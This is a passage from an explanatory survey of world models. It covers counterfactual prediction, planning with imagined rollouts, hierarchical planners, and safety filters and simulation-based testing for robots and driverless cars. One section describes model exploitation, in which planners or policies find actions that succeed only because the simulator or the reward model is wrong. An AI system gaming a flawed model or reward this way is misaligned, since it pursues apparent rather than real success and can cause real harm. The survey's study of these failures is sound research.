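What-If World covers interventions but not counterfactuals, which are harder to answer when something that affected the event was hidden. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) illustrates this with a boat that sets out on a heading while a hidden current pushes it off course. A world model trained on many trips predicts the boat's average final position over all currents, and no model can do better before the trip. The boat's actual position afterwards shows how strongly the current pushed this time. But when asked where another heading would have led in that same current, the trained model still predicts an average over all currents.

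The paper proves that no amount of training on what actually happened can fix this. A simplified boat shows why. Suppose it motors either forwards or backwards, and covers 10 metres, give or take 2. There are two possible explanations for the variation:

1. *A current.* It shifts each trip by up to 2 metres in either direction.
2. *A worn motor.* There is no current, but the motor delivers anywhere from 80% to 120% of the distance asked for.

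Under both explanations, forward trips end 8 to 12 metres ahead and backward trips end 8 to 12 metres behind. If all values in these ranges are equally likely, the records look the same. But if a forward trip ends 12 metres ahead, the two explanations lead to different answers about where the boat would have ended if it had gone backwards. With a current, it would have ended 8 metres behind, because the same current would have held it back. With a worn motor, it would have ended 12 metres behind. The records can't show which answer is right, because they never contain two trips with the same hidden disturbance and different actions.

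A model that generates many possible futures from random noise, as Dreamer 4 does, still doesn't determine what would have happened under a different action. One could find the noise that would have produced the observed outcome and reuse it with the other action, but training determines only the distribution of outcomes for each action. Someone could change which noise produces which outcome, separately for each action, without changing any of the model's predictions, and every such change would give different counterfactuals. Pearl's recipe worked in the earlier mug example because a formula specified how friction acts on the mug.

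### Reusing the surprise

The paper's remedy takes the observed outcome and adds the difference that the model predicts between the two actions. If M is the trained world model, then:

```
counterfactual = observed outcome
                 + M(state, other action)
                 − M(state, actual action)
```

For the simplified boat, M predicts 10 metres ahead if the boat goes forwards and 10 metres behind if it goes backwards. The boat went forwards and ended up 12 metres ahead, 2 metres further than predicted. Adding this difference to the backwards prediction gives −10 + 2 = −8, or 8 metres behind, which is right if a current caused the difference. The method needs no extra training and doesn't require working out what the current was.

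The method assumes that the action and the disturbance push on the system as separate forces. Over a short time, the effects of the two forces nearly add up, because each can change the other's effect only by first moving the system, and neither can move it far. Halving the duration therefore cuts the share of the disturbance's effect that the method gets wrong, measured in squared error, to about a quarter of its previous value. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no other method with the same information can reduce the error at a faster rate.

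The main experiments used simulators of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm reaching for a point, and a vessel carrying liquid. The world models were JEPAs with ready-made image encoders. Their score was R², the share of the variation in the true positions and angles that their predictions explained. The ordinary world models scored 38–46%, and the same models scored 86–96% with the correction.

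Several comparisons indicate that the gain comes from information in the observed outcome about that particular event. A predictor that knew the exact simulator but not the outcome reached only 49–51%. Copying the observed outcome and ignoring the change of action scored 7–44%. Feeding in outcomes from other events scored between −15% and 6%, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

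The highest figures depended on a small network that translated codes into positions and angles, trained on frames where those values were known. When the researchers applied the correction directly to the codes, R² was 73–94%. A fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, needed sixteen times as much data to pass 90%. The researchers had also set the disturbances to cause about half of the variation, which left a lot for the correction to explain.

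### Where the correction breaks down

If a worn motor caused the boat's unexpected movement, the correction makes the answer worse. It gives 8 metres behind when the truth is 12, while the uncorrected average of 10 is closer. The same happened in the experiments. When a fault in the robot hand scaled the command instead of adding to it, the corrected models' R² fell to about −12%, while the uncorrected models reached 41–42%.

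Contact is another problem because a pusher may touch a block with one action and miss it with another, so the outcome jumps instead of changing smoothly. In a simulated pushing task, the correction did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact averages from the simulator. For the same reason, it could not reliably predict whether the mug would have hit a glass.

The correction also needs quantities that can be meaningfully added, such as positions. When applied to raw pixels, it left a dark imprint of the boat and a blurred copy, and the squared error in the boat's position was nearly six times as large as when the researchers ignored the outcome. A video generator would therefore first need a way to extract positions from its pictures.

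For the sliding mug, the correction works well for a slightly harder push but less well for a much harder one. When pushed at 1.5 metres per second, the mug stops after 0.35 metres, 0.04 metres short of the average for tables with a friction coefficient between 0.25 and 0.35. At 1.7 metres per second the average is 0.50 metres, so subtracting 0.04 gives 0.46, close to the true answer of 0.45. At 3 metres per second, the same subtraction gives about 1.5 metres, but the true answer is 1.40. Friction has a much larger effect on a long slide, so the shortfall from the gentle push is too small a correction.

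For the boat, it matters how much the current differs between the places the two headings lead to. The researchers made the eddies smaller without changing the current's speed. When the shortest waves were five boat lengths long, the correction left 8% of the uncorrected squared error, even with exact averages. At 1.25 boat lengths, it left 49%. Changing how fast the eddies drifted made almost no difference.

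Engineers can sometimes spot a problem in the records. If larger commands produce more widely scattered outcomes, the disturbance probably scales the command. But they can't confirm from records alone that the method is safe. The simplified boat's forward and backward trips vary equally, so its records would reveal no problem. Engineers need some other source, such as knowledge of the machine, a simulator, or trials that repeat two actions under the same lasting disturbance. The recorded actions must also not depend on anything hidden from the model. The rough and smooth tables violated this condition, and so would a skipper who felt a hidden current and steered against it.

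All the experiments took place in simulators and covered one short transition at a time.

### A model for contacts, not yet tested

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a world model for robot manipulation, which depends on contact between objects. In its example, a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one. The model would infer hidden properties such as mass and friction, and any chance disturbance, from how the blocks move. It would then build a graph of which objects act on which, here linking the gripper to the red block and the red block to the blue one. To predict what would have happened if the arm had grasped the red block instead, the model would keep the inferred properties and disturbance but build a new graph, which may not link the blocks. Objects that neither action affects would stay where they were observed.

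The simple correction applies the same average difference between two actions to every event, so it fails when that difference depends on the situation. In Yang and colleagues' model, the difference varies with the inferred situation, so a push can shift the second block when the first is heavy but not when the first is light.

The paper proves three results. First, ordinary prediction answers intervention questions correctly if the recorded actions depended only on information that the model also has and the records cover the action in question. Second, records of single actions aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions, which agrees with the boat example. Third, if two plans tend to succeed and fail together, comparing them under the same imagined conditions takes fewer rollouts than comparing them under separately drawn ones.

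Yang and colleagues have not tested the model itself. They describe simulators, rival methods and measures for a proposed experiment but report no results, so there is no evidence so far that the graphs would make counterfactuals more accurate, carry over to new numbers of objects or improve a robot's decisions.

One part of the design also seems weaker than claimed. To make the inferred situation independent of the action, training includes a round trip. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation from that outcome, and must then recover what really happened. Both explanations of the simplified boat would pass this check. If the motor is worn, a forward trip of 12 metres implies that the boat travels 120% of the distance asked for. The predicted backward trip then ends 12 metres behind the start, which again implies 120%. If there is a current, the predicted backward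 trip ends 8 metres behind the start, and inferring the current from that trip gives 12 metres for the forward trip again. The choice between the two explanations has to come from the model's assumed structure, or from simulator runs that repeat one situation with different actions, which Yang and colleagues include as an optional part of training.

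## How does an agent test plans in imagination?

An agent with a world model can choose what to do by running the model once for each action it is considering, comparing the predicted outcomes and carrying out the best action. This is easy when the only decision is how hard to push a mug. But a robot arm that has to fetch the mug must choose a sequence of movements, and there are far too many sequences to try them all.

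### Searching for a good plan

Many planners search with the *cross-entropy method*, which keeps a probability distribution over possible plans and repeatedly shifts it towards the ones that did best in simulation. Suppose the agent wants to make the mug stop after 0.30 metres with a single push, on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3.

1. *Propose.* The program draws eight speeds from a broad distribution, say 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3 metres per second.
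2. *Simulate.* It runs a rollout for each speed. The slides range from 0.11 to 0.90 metres.
3. *Score.* It compares each stopping point with the target. The pushes at 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 metres per second come closest, with misses of about 3, 6 and 8 centimetres.
4. *Refine.* It fits a new distribution to these three speeds, with a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and draws the next eight speeds from that.

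A few more rounds bring the speeds close to the right answer, 1.33 metres per second. For a longer plan, each draw is a list of actions instead of one speed, and the score usually depends on where the rollout ends.

In *model-predictive control*, the agent carries out only the first action or first few actions of its best plan, observes the result and plans again. If a hand slides the mug along a table that is rougher than the model assumes, the mug will lag behind its predicted position after the first movement, but the next plan will start from the mug's real position.

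Testing plans in imagination takes a lot of computing. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner for a real robot arm that draws 2,400 sequences of six steps, refits its distribution to the best 20, and does this 15 times before every movement. That is 36,000 rollouts, or 216,000 predicted states, per movement.

### Planning now or practising beforehand

An agent can also use imagined rollouts in advance to train a *policy*, a network that turns an observation directly into an action, and then act without looking ahead. The heavy computation happens once, in training, so the agent doesn't have to search at every decision as a planner does. But a planner can pursue a new goal immediately if its model predicts what actions do regardless of the goal, while a policy that has never practised the task may need more training. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World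 Models* (2026) uses one type of world model in both ways, for planning in Flappy Bird and for training a policy for Atari Boxing.

Dreamer trains a policy. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4's policy rarely found diamonds but did much better on the steps that lead up to them. Hafner and colleagues report that it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%. An agent that started from the language model Gemma 3 and learned to imitate human players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

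Some of this advantage comes from the world model's codes rather than from imagined practice. To isolate the effect of the practice, Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 before it began. The practice made the agent faster and more successful, and helped most with the hardest items to get.

### Small errors, repeated

Longer rollouts are less reliable because errors compound. An error that grows by 5% per step is 1.6 times its original size after ten steps and about 11.5 times after 50. The model also makes new errors. If each of the 50 steps adds an error of one millimetre in the same direction, the total is 5 centimetres without growth and 21 centimetres with 5% growth per step.

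How fast errors grow depends on the situation. If a model puts a resting mug one centimetre too far to the left, the error stays at one centimetre. But if the mug is about to clip a glass, the same error can change whether the model predicts a collision and become large in a single step.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a limit on how much a policy's total reward in the real world can differ from its total in the model:

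```
gap ≤ reward error × 1 / (1 − γ)
    + dynamics error × γ Lr (1 + Lp) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ Lf (1 + Lp)))
```

The *dynamics error* is the model's largest mistake in predicting one step, and the *reward error* is its largest mistake in scoring one. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Lf is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states, Lr is the most that rewards can differ per unit of that difference, and Lp measures how strongly the policy reacts to it. If γ is 0.9, Lr is 1 and Lp is 0, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10. It multiplies the dynamics error by about 16 if Lf is 0.5, and by about 164 if Lf is 1.05.

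The limit held in all 525 small test systems, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the actual gap. It also applies only if γ × Lf × (1 + Lp) is below 1. If differences grow by 5% per step, γ must be below about 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away would count for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. Dreamer 4 uses a γ of 0.997, so the formula could cover it only if differences grew by less than about 0.3% per step. Its long-range success is therefore an experimental result without a guarantee of this kind.

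### Plans that work only in the model

Ordinary prediction errors can make a good plan look bad or a bad plan look good. Because a search picks the plan that looks best, it tends to pick one the model overrates. Suppose 10,000 plans are equally good and the model misjudges each by an independent random amount. The best-looking plan will seem almost four standard deviations better than it is. With ten plans, the figure would be only about 1.5, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate.

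This is *model exploitation*, in which a planner or policy finds actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. Suppose the task is to get a mug past a glass, in a simulator that checks for collisions only every tenth of a second. At 2 metres per second the mug moves 20 centimetres between checks, so it can pass through the glass, as the falling compact disc passed through the one below it. A planner that tries enough speeds will find one that works in the simulator and recommend a push that breaks the real glass.

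Learned models have similar gaps. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, the best rival. After the player had placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared. An agent that practised building there could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to make a house.

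Timor and colleagues show that random errors in a learned reward average out over many rollouts, but a consistent bias remains. If the reward model overrates mugs near the edge of the table, the policy will learn to put them there.

One remedy is to keep the search close to the model's training data. *FF-JEPA*, by Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), draws its first candidate actions from a distribution fitted to that data. Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for departing from a copy that imitates human players. The training also uses only whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a huge imagined reward has no more influence than a small one. The drawback is that the agent may pass over a good plan because nobody has tried it.

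Another remedy is to keep correcting the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the updated policy reaches, and describes a system that feeds that policy's rollouts back into the model. Collecting rollouts on a real robot takes time and can be dangerous, which is why Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings.

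Engineers can also train several models and distrust plans on which they disagree, but this multiplies the computing required and misses errors that all the models share. Shorter rollouts limit compounding error, but the agent needs an estimate of what happens after the rollout ends, and the planner can exploit errors in that estimate too. Frequent replanning corrects many small errors but can't help if the first action breaks the glass.

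### Planning through subgoals

A planner can fail at some tasks even when its model is good. To move a cup to the place shown in a goal picture, a robot arm first has to reach for the cup, grasp it and lift it. These movements can make the scene look less like the picture, so a planner that scores rollouts by their similarity to the picture tends to reject them.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, from April 2026, addresses this with two world models that use the same codes. The upper model predicts the result of up to four seconds of movement, which a network compresses into a *macro-action* of four numbers. The upper planner searches for two macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the predicted state after the first becomes a subgoal. The lower planner searches for arm movements that reach the subgoal. After the robot makes one movement, both planners start again.

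Long steps also reduce compounding error. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower model takes up to 16 steps and the upper model takes one. In a test on recorded robot data, the lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate from about one and a half seconds onward.

On a real arm with a two-finger gripper, the two-level planner picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of 50 trials, and did the same with a box in 60%. The comparison planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, used the same lower model and training data but planned at only one level, and failed every time with both objects. Two-level planning also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%.

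The researchers then gave the one-level planner a picture of the arm at the point of grasping as an intermediate goal. Its success rose from 0% to 80% with both objects, matching the two-level planner given the same picture. The lower model could therefore already predict the necessary movements, and the one-level planner had failed because of its search. This matters for judging what a system knows, because a model can answer what-if questions well even if the planner using it never tries the right ones.

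These tasks are short and simple, involving a cup, a box and some drawers. Someone has to supply a picture of the finished result and the arm's final position. The 50 trials with each object were ten set-ups repeated five times, and the repeats mostly had the same result, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent tests. Success also fell as tasks grew longer. In a simulation where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the two-level planner succeeded in 89% of the shortest tasks and 61% of tasks three times as long, while the one-level version fell from 84% to 17%.

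### Ignoring the ant's legs

The two-level planner compares states in the same code at both levels, although a distant goal may need less detail than the next movement. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several joint-embedding models (JEPAs), each with its own code and each predicting further ahead than the one below. The upper codes keep what stays predictable over longer times and tend to lose the rest.

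In the main test, Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a place shown in a picture. The robot's legs swing back and forth many times while its body slowly crosses the maze. The upper codes kept the body's position and lost much of the leg pose. In the lowest code, nearly all distant places looked about equally far from the goal, which gave the planner little guidance. In the upper codes, distances to the goal rose smoothly along the corridors.

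LeWM, a one-level planner, succeeded in 18% of 50 tasks, averaged over three training runs. Three-level H-JEPA succeeded in 73% and used less computation. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the two-level robot planner's design to the maze, using three time scales but one shared code, and H-JEPA did nearly twice as well. When they kept one-level planning but measured the distance to the goal in H-JEPA's top code, success was only 22%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining subgoals with the more abstract codes.

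The maze suits this method well. The task is solved when the body is close enough to the goal, whatever the legs are doing, so the planner can ignore them. The camera and background also stay fixed. On a four-room navigation task, H-JEPA did about as well as the version with a shared code. On the block-pushing task, the three-level version did poorly even when given the most computation, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough long training examples.

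The upper levels select what is predictable, which isn't always what matters. When Zhang and colleagues first trained models on videos of real robots in many different rooms, the codes kept information about the room but not the robot's arm. They fixed this by also training the network to infer the action taken between two states. They didn't run the resulting plans on a robot, but the hand paths H-JEPA planned were closer to those of human operators than the one-level planner's were.

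In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different upper level, which generates states reachable from the current one and lets a lower model choose the actions. They report a 135% improvement over one-level planning in navigation and manipulation tasks.

### Planners and policies

Many of the strongest robot controllers don't run explicit rollouts. Vision-language-action models take a camera picture and an instruction, and output movements directly. They learn mostly from recordings of robots that people operated. The two-level planner's developers tested three such policies on the same arm:

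| | Cup | Box | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level planner | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0.5-DROID | 68% | 36% | not tested |
| π0-FAST-DROID | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |

With the cup, the planner beat π0.5-DROID by one trial out of 50. Its lead with the box is larger, but the two π models received instructions in words, while the planner and Octo received a picture of the intended result. The planner's clearer advantage is that it learned from about 130 hours of recordings, roughly 1/77 as much as the policies.

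Other comparisons are also close. Masip and colleagues' planner learns from demonstration videos what should happen next in a task, then searches for actions that bring it about, so it doesn't need a goal picture. At long distances it beat planners that work from goal pictures, but it was only comparable to a Diffusion Policy, which runs no rollouts and learned from the same demonstrations. The policy needed a record of the demonstrators' actions, though, which the planner could do without because it had learned the effects of actions from other recordings.

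*WARP-JEPA* (2026) trains networks to propose the actions that H-JEPA would otherwise search for, which made planning about 3 to 19 times faster. In the three-level maze test, success rose from 59% with the ordinary search to 81% with the best-performing proposal networks. The 59% is lower than Zhang and colleagues' 73%, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. At four levels, the same type of network did slightly worse than the search on the four-room task.

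These results show that looking ahead can let an agent use general data about what actions do in tasks for which nobody has recorded the right actions. They don't show that an agent must look ahead to act well. A policy may also have learned to anticipate consequences internally, and we can't tell from its success rate alone whether it has.

### When to simulate at all

Each extra rollout takes time, and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with search depth. With five possible actions per step, there are 125 sequences of three steps and almost ten million of ten. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this tradeoff for language-based agents, in which a shallow search takes little computation but covers only a few steps ahead, while a deep one takes far more computation.

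Hamrick (2017), in *Metareasoning and Mental Simulation*, studied how people handle this. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about one's own reasoning, including decisions about which simulations to run, how many to run, and when to use a rule instead. Her experiments indicate that people take longer when an outcome is a close call, as with the ball and the hole, and choose the simulations they expect to be most informative. Further rollouts are unnecessary when a push is too gentle to send the mug over the edge, but when the outcome is uncertain, relying on only one or two rollouts could easily mislead.

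Language models have been poor at these decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5, the option of trying actions in a simulator. In four interactive tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. Even so, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

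Llama 4 Maverick called the simulator in almost every task, GPT-5 in about a fifth, and one small Qwen model in 7%. Models that called it frequently tended to get stuck in replanning loops. Success was lower in tasks with more calls, but this doesn't prove that the calls lowered it, because models may call the simulator more often when a task is hard. Qian and colleagues also found that models tended to simulate only their top guess to confirm it. They suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them.

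All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Later systems learn when to simulate instead of relying on instructions in a prompt. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the agent chooses at each step how far to look ahead, and it acts immediately if it chooses zero. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) first teaches a model to generate images of the results of its actions, then rewards it only for completing tasks. The model learns from this reward when to imagine more alternatives, and this skill carried over to unfamiliar settings in four environments.

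Even an agent with a good simulator benefits from using it selectively, because it may already have the information it needs. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that generating extra views for every spatial question wasted computation and sometimes misled the model. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports small gains for agents that operate a computer while following a tutorial. In one method it tested, a language model imagined the effects of three candidate actions, three times each. A tutorial already lists steps that work, so imagining outcomes probably adds little, much as people stopped imagining the gears once they knew the rule.

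## Can imagined scenarios warn of hazards?

A planner runs rollouts to find an action that works, but rollouts can also reveal actions that would do harm. A robot can use them to check an action just before taking it. It has only a fraction of a second to do this, but it only has to consider its current situation. A company can also test a whole system in simulation before releasing it. Such a test can take weeks, but it has to cover situations that have not arisen yet.

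### Robots that veto their own actions

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and colleagues built robots that check their next move with an internal simulator, which Winfield calls a *consequence engine*. Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) describes how the engine models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving nearby. It simulates every action the robot could take next, evaluates the outcomes, and sends its recommendations to the robot's ordinary controller. The controller can work without the engine, which mainly rules out actions. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, one version simulated about 30 actions every half second, each covering about 70 centimetres of movement.

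In one experiment, a robot with a simulation engine had to reach the far end of a corridor where five other robots, standing in for people, wandered about with only simple obstacle avoidance. The engine assumed that each would keep its speed and direction unless something blocked it. The robot with the engine travelled slightly further than one that only reacted to obstacles, but no other robot came within its safety distance.

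The assumption that another robot will go straight on can fail when that robot is also looking ahead. Winfield's group had two robots with simulation engines approach each other. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned the same way at the same moment, because each engine had predicted that the other robot would not turn, and they sidestepped back and forth before getting past.

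In the best-known experiments, a marked area of floor stood for a hole. A robot with a simulation engine was on its way to a goal when another robot, playing a human who hadn't noticed the hole, headed straight for it. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) gives the first robot's rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least bad outcome for the human, even if that means a collision. The robot left its route, intercepted the other robot and prevented the fall in every run.

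The researchers then added a second robot playing a human, also heading for danger. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was always time to save one. It would start towards one, switch to the other and arrive too late for both. Later trials with humanoid robots showed the same switching. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes the switching partly to the engine re-evaluating every action about once a second.

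A rule that made the robot finish one rescue unless the other was clearly more urgent would probably have fixed this. Winfield's group left out any such rule on purpose, partly because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save first. Better predictions would not have fixed the problem, since the robot could predict each outcome accurately and still lose time by changing course.

### Acting before it is too late

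The consequence engine simulates less than a metre ahead, and some failures become unavoidable long before they happen. Suppose a robot hand slides a mug towards the edge of a table at 1.5 metres per second and can slow it by at most 6 metres per second every second. The mug needs 19 centimetres to stop, so if it is 15 centimetres from the edge, the robot can no longer keep it on the table.

*Reachability analysis* identifies all such states. It starts from a margin m(s), which is negative in states that count as failures. For the mug, the margin can be the distance left to the edge. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever reach from state s if it does its best from now on:

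```
V(s) = min( m(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) )
```

When the mug is 30 centimetres from the edge, V is about 11 centimetres, because the mug can stop that far short of the edge. At 15 centimetres, V is about −4 centimetres, so a fall is certain. A *safety filter* uses V to check each action that a person or a policy proposes. It predicts the resulting state and allows the action if V is well above zero there. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

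It is hard to write down a margin or a transition rule for sweets spilling out of a bag, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a learned world model in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They recorded 1,300 sequences of a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. A classifier learned to recognise spills from the model's latent states, and another network learned V by trial and error in the model's rollouts.

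They then deliberately trained a bad policy by having people demonstrate lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. On an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those 4 spills were a single Skittle. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

Such a filter can warn of a failure before it happens. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a 28-step sequence that ended with those two lying flat, the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, but V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

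The filter failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer than Skittles bags. It worked well with Skittles bags in other colours, which probably move in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can guard only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some accidents.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Gaps in a world model can make a safety filter too restrictive or too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on a simulated car that only ever drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a collision as unavoidable wherever the car needed to turn right to avoid an obstacle. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the more dangerous error. Their model had never seen a car enter a certain forbidden area.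 When they had it predict such a drive, the predicted car jumped out of the area to a safe spot, so a filter based on the model would have allowed the drive.

Seo and colleagues designed their filter to treat the model's uncertainty as a danger in itself. When several networks disagree strongly about the next latent state, the filter counts it as a failure. They set the threshold by measuring the disagreement on recordings of familiar situations. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block out from under another, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also intervened far more often, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

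*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a mistake that such networks can share. Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone to a simulated road, which made the car travel one and a half times as fast as in the training data. The networks' outputs still agreed, so the filter did not intervene, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. It calculates from recent errors how far off the next prediction might be, searches that range for the worst state, and uses the value of V there. If the model has lately been underestimating the mug's speed by up to 0.3 metres per second, the filter allows for a speed of 1.8 metres per second instead of the predicted 1.5, and intervenes 27 centimetres from the edge instead of 19.

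Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs with a real arm that carried a tomato in a dustpan to a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, some of which had ended with the tomato on the floor. When the pictures reached the filter late, their own filter prevented twice as many of these failures as the best of the others. But it works only if the errors show up while there is still time to act, and it does not guarantee safety.

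Filters also mistakenly refuse safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, traced many of these refusals to information missing from the latent state. In their simulated maze, a robot steers a ball past a block that appears only in the camera picture. The world model was a joint-embedding model (JEPA) that had also learned to infer the robot's actions, but its codes did not include the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, depending only on where the block stood. A filter that used these codes gave both scenes the same verdict in every pair.

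Mootz and colleagues set each filter to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. They compared the filter that used the world model's codes with one that had its own encoder, trained only to tell safe actions from dangerous ones:

| | World model's codes | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Dangers caused by the block let through | 15% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 72% |

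Without a filter, the robot also reached 72% of its goals, but almost half of its runs ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. With the separate encoder, about 7% of runs ended that way. Both filters met the 2% limit for missed dangerous actions overall, but one missed about 14% of those involving the block. A low average miss rate can therefore hide a weakness against a particular danger.

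### Tests before release

Developers need to know how a driverless car would cope with a tornado before it encounters one. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) generates scenes of rare hazards like this with a world model adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Its examples include a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. The model produces camera images and readings for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the weather with a typed instruction, move other road users around, or replay a recorded drive with a different choice, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

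Waymo started from Genie 3 because its own cars have never encountered most of these situations, while Genie 3 learned from a vast and varied collection of videos. This widens the range of scenes but does not ensure that the simulated car behaves correctly in them. Some general video models generated a convincing icy road, but the car stopped in about the same distance as on a dry one. A driving system tested in such a world could pass an ice test that it should fail. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely simulated drives match real ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a different arrangement that avoids part of the problem, in which a world model called OmniDreams generates only what the car's sensors would register and a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics.

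Developers of robot policies have measured how closely results in generated video match results in the real world. They give a video model the first picture of a real trial and let the policy act in the generated video. A vision-language model or a person then judges whether the robot succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies this way and found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world performance. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replayed six policies' recorded actions, using the same 90 situations for each policy, and found a correlation of 0.983. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.877, for policies that differed more widely in design and training.

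These correlations show that a video model can identify the better policy, but not that its success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in the model. The correlation is 1 because the points lie on a straight line, but the model underestimates how often each policy fails. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore calls for models used in testing to reproduce each policy's success rate and "risk profile" as well as the ranking.

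Some evidence suggests that video models tend to show robots succeeding too often. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the model than on real robots. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed a finished task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Its own model, trained further to make the video follow the robot's actions, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

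Judgments of individual trials are much less reliable than rankings of policies. *WorldLine* (2026) reports that the best of the models it compared was right about 74% of trials. A model with that accuracy can still rank policies almost perfectly. If it misclassifies 26% of successes and 26% of failures, a policy that really succeeds in a share p of trials will appear to succeed in 0.26 + 0.48p of them. Apparent success rises with p, so with enough trials the ranking comes out right. But a policy that fails once in 100 trials then scores 73.5%, and one that fails once in 1,000 scores 74.0%. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of trials of each, even though the first fails ten times as often.

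### The tool on the scaffold

Davis and Marcus describe someone standing under a scaffold who notices a tool balanced precariously on it. To find out whether it is safe to stay, the person simulates the tool's fall several times. The tool misses every time, and the person wrongly concludes that there is no need to worry.

A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws its starting conditions at random, can easily mislead in this way. If the tool would hit the person in 1% of cases, each rollout has a 99% chance of showing a miss, and the chance that 100 independent rollouts all do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

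The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the chance of harm when no rollout ends in harm. If that chance is p, then n rollouts all end without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. If the chance of harm were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one harmful rollout.

| Rollouts, all without harm | Chance of missing a 1% danger | Largest danger not ruled out (95% confidence) |
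|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Even after 300 harmless rollouts, the risk of harm could still be about 1%. Someone who took a 1% risk on each of 250 working days would have a 92% chance of being harmed at least once. To rule out a risk of one in a million per trip, a car maker would need about three million simulated trips without an accident.

These limits also assume that the rollouts resemble what will really happen. If the simulator leaves out wind, the person can't learn about gusts from its rollouts, even by running three million instead of 300. The limits depend on the starting conditions as well. Mootz and colleagues set their 2% limit using random pushes, so it doesn't automatically hold for pushes that a planner chooses.

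### Looking for accidents on purpose

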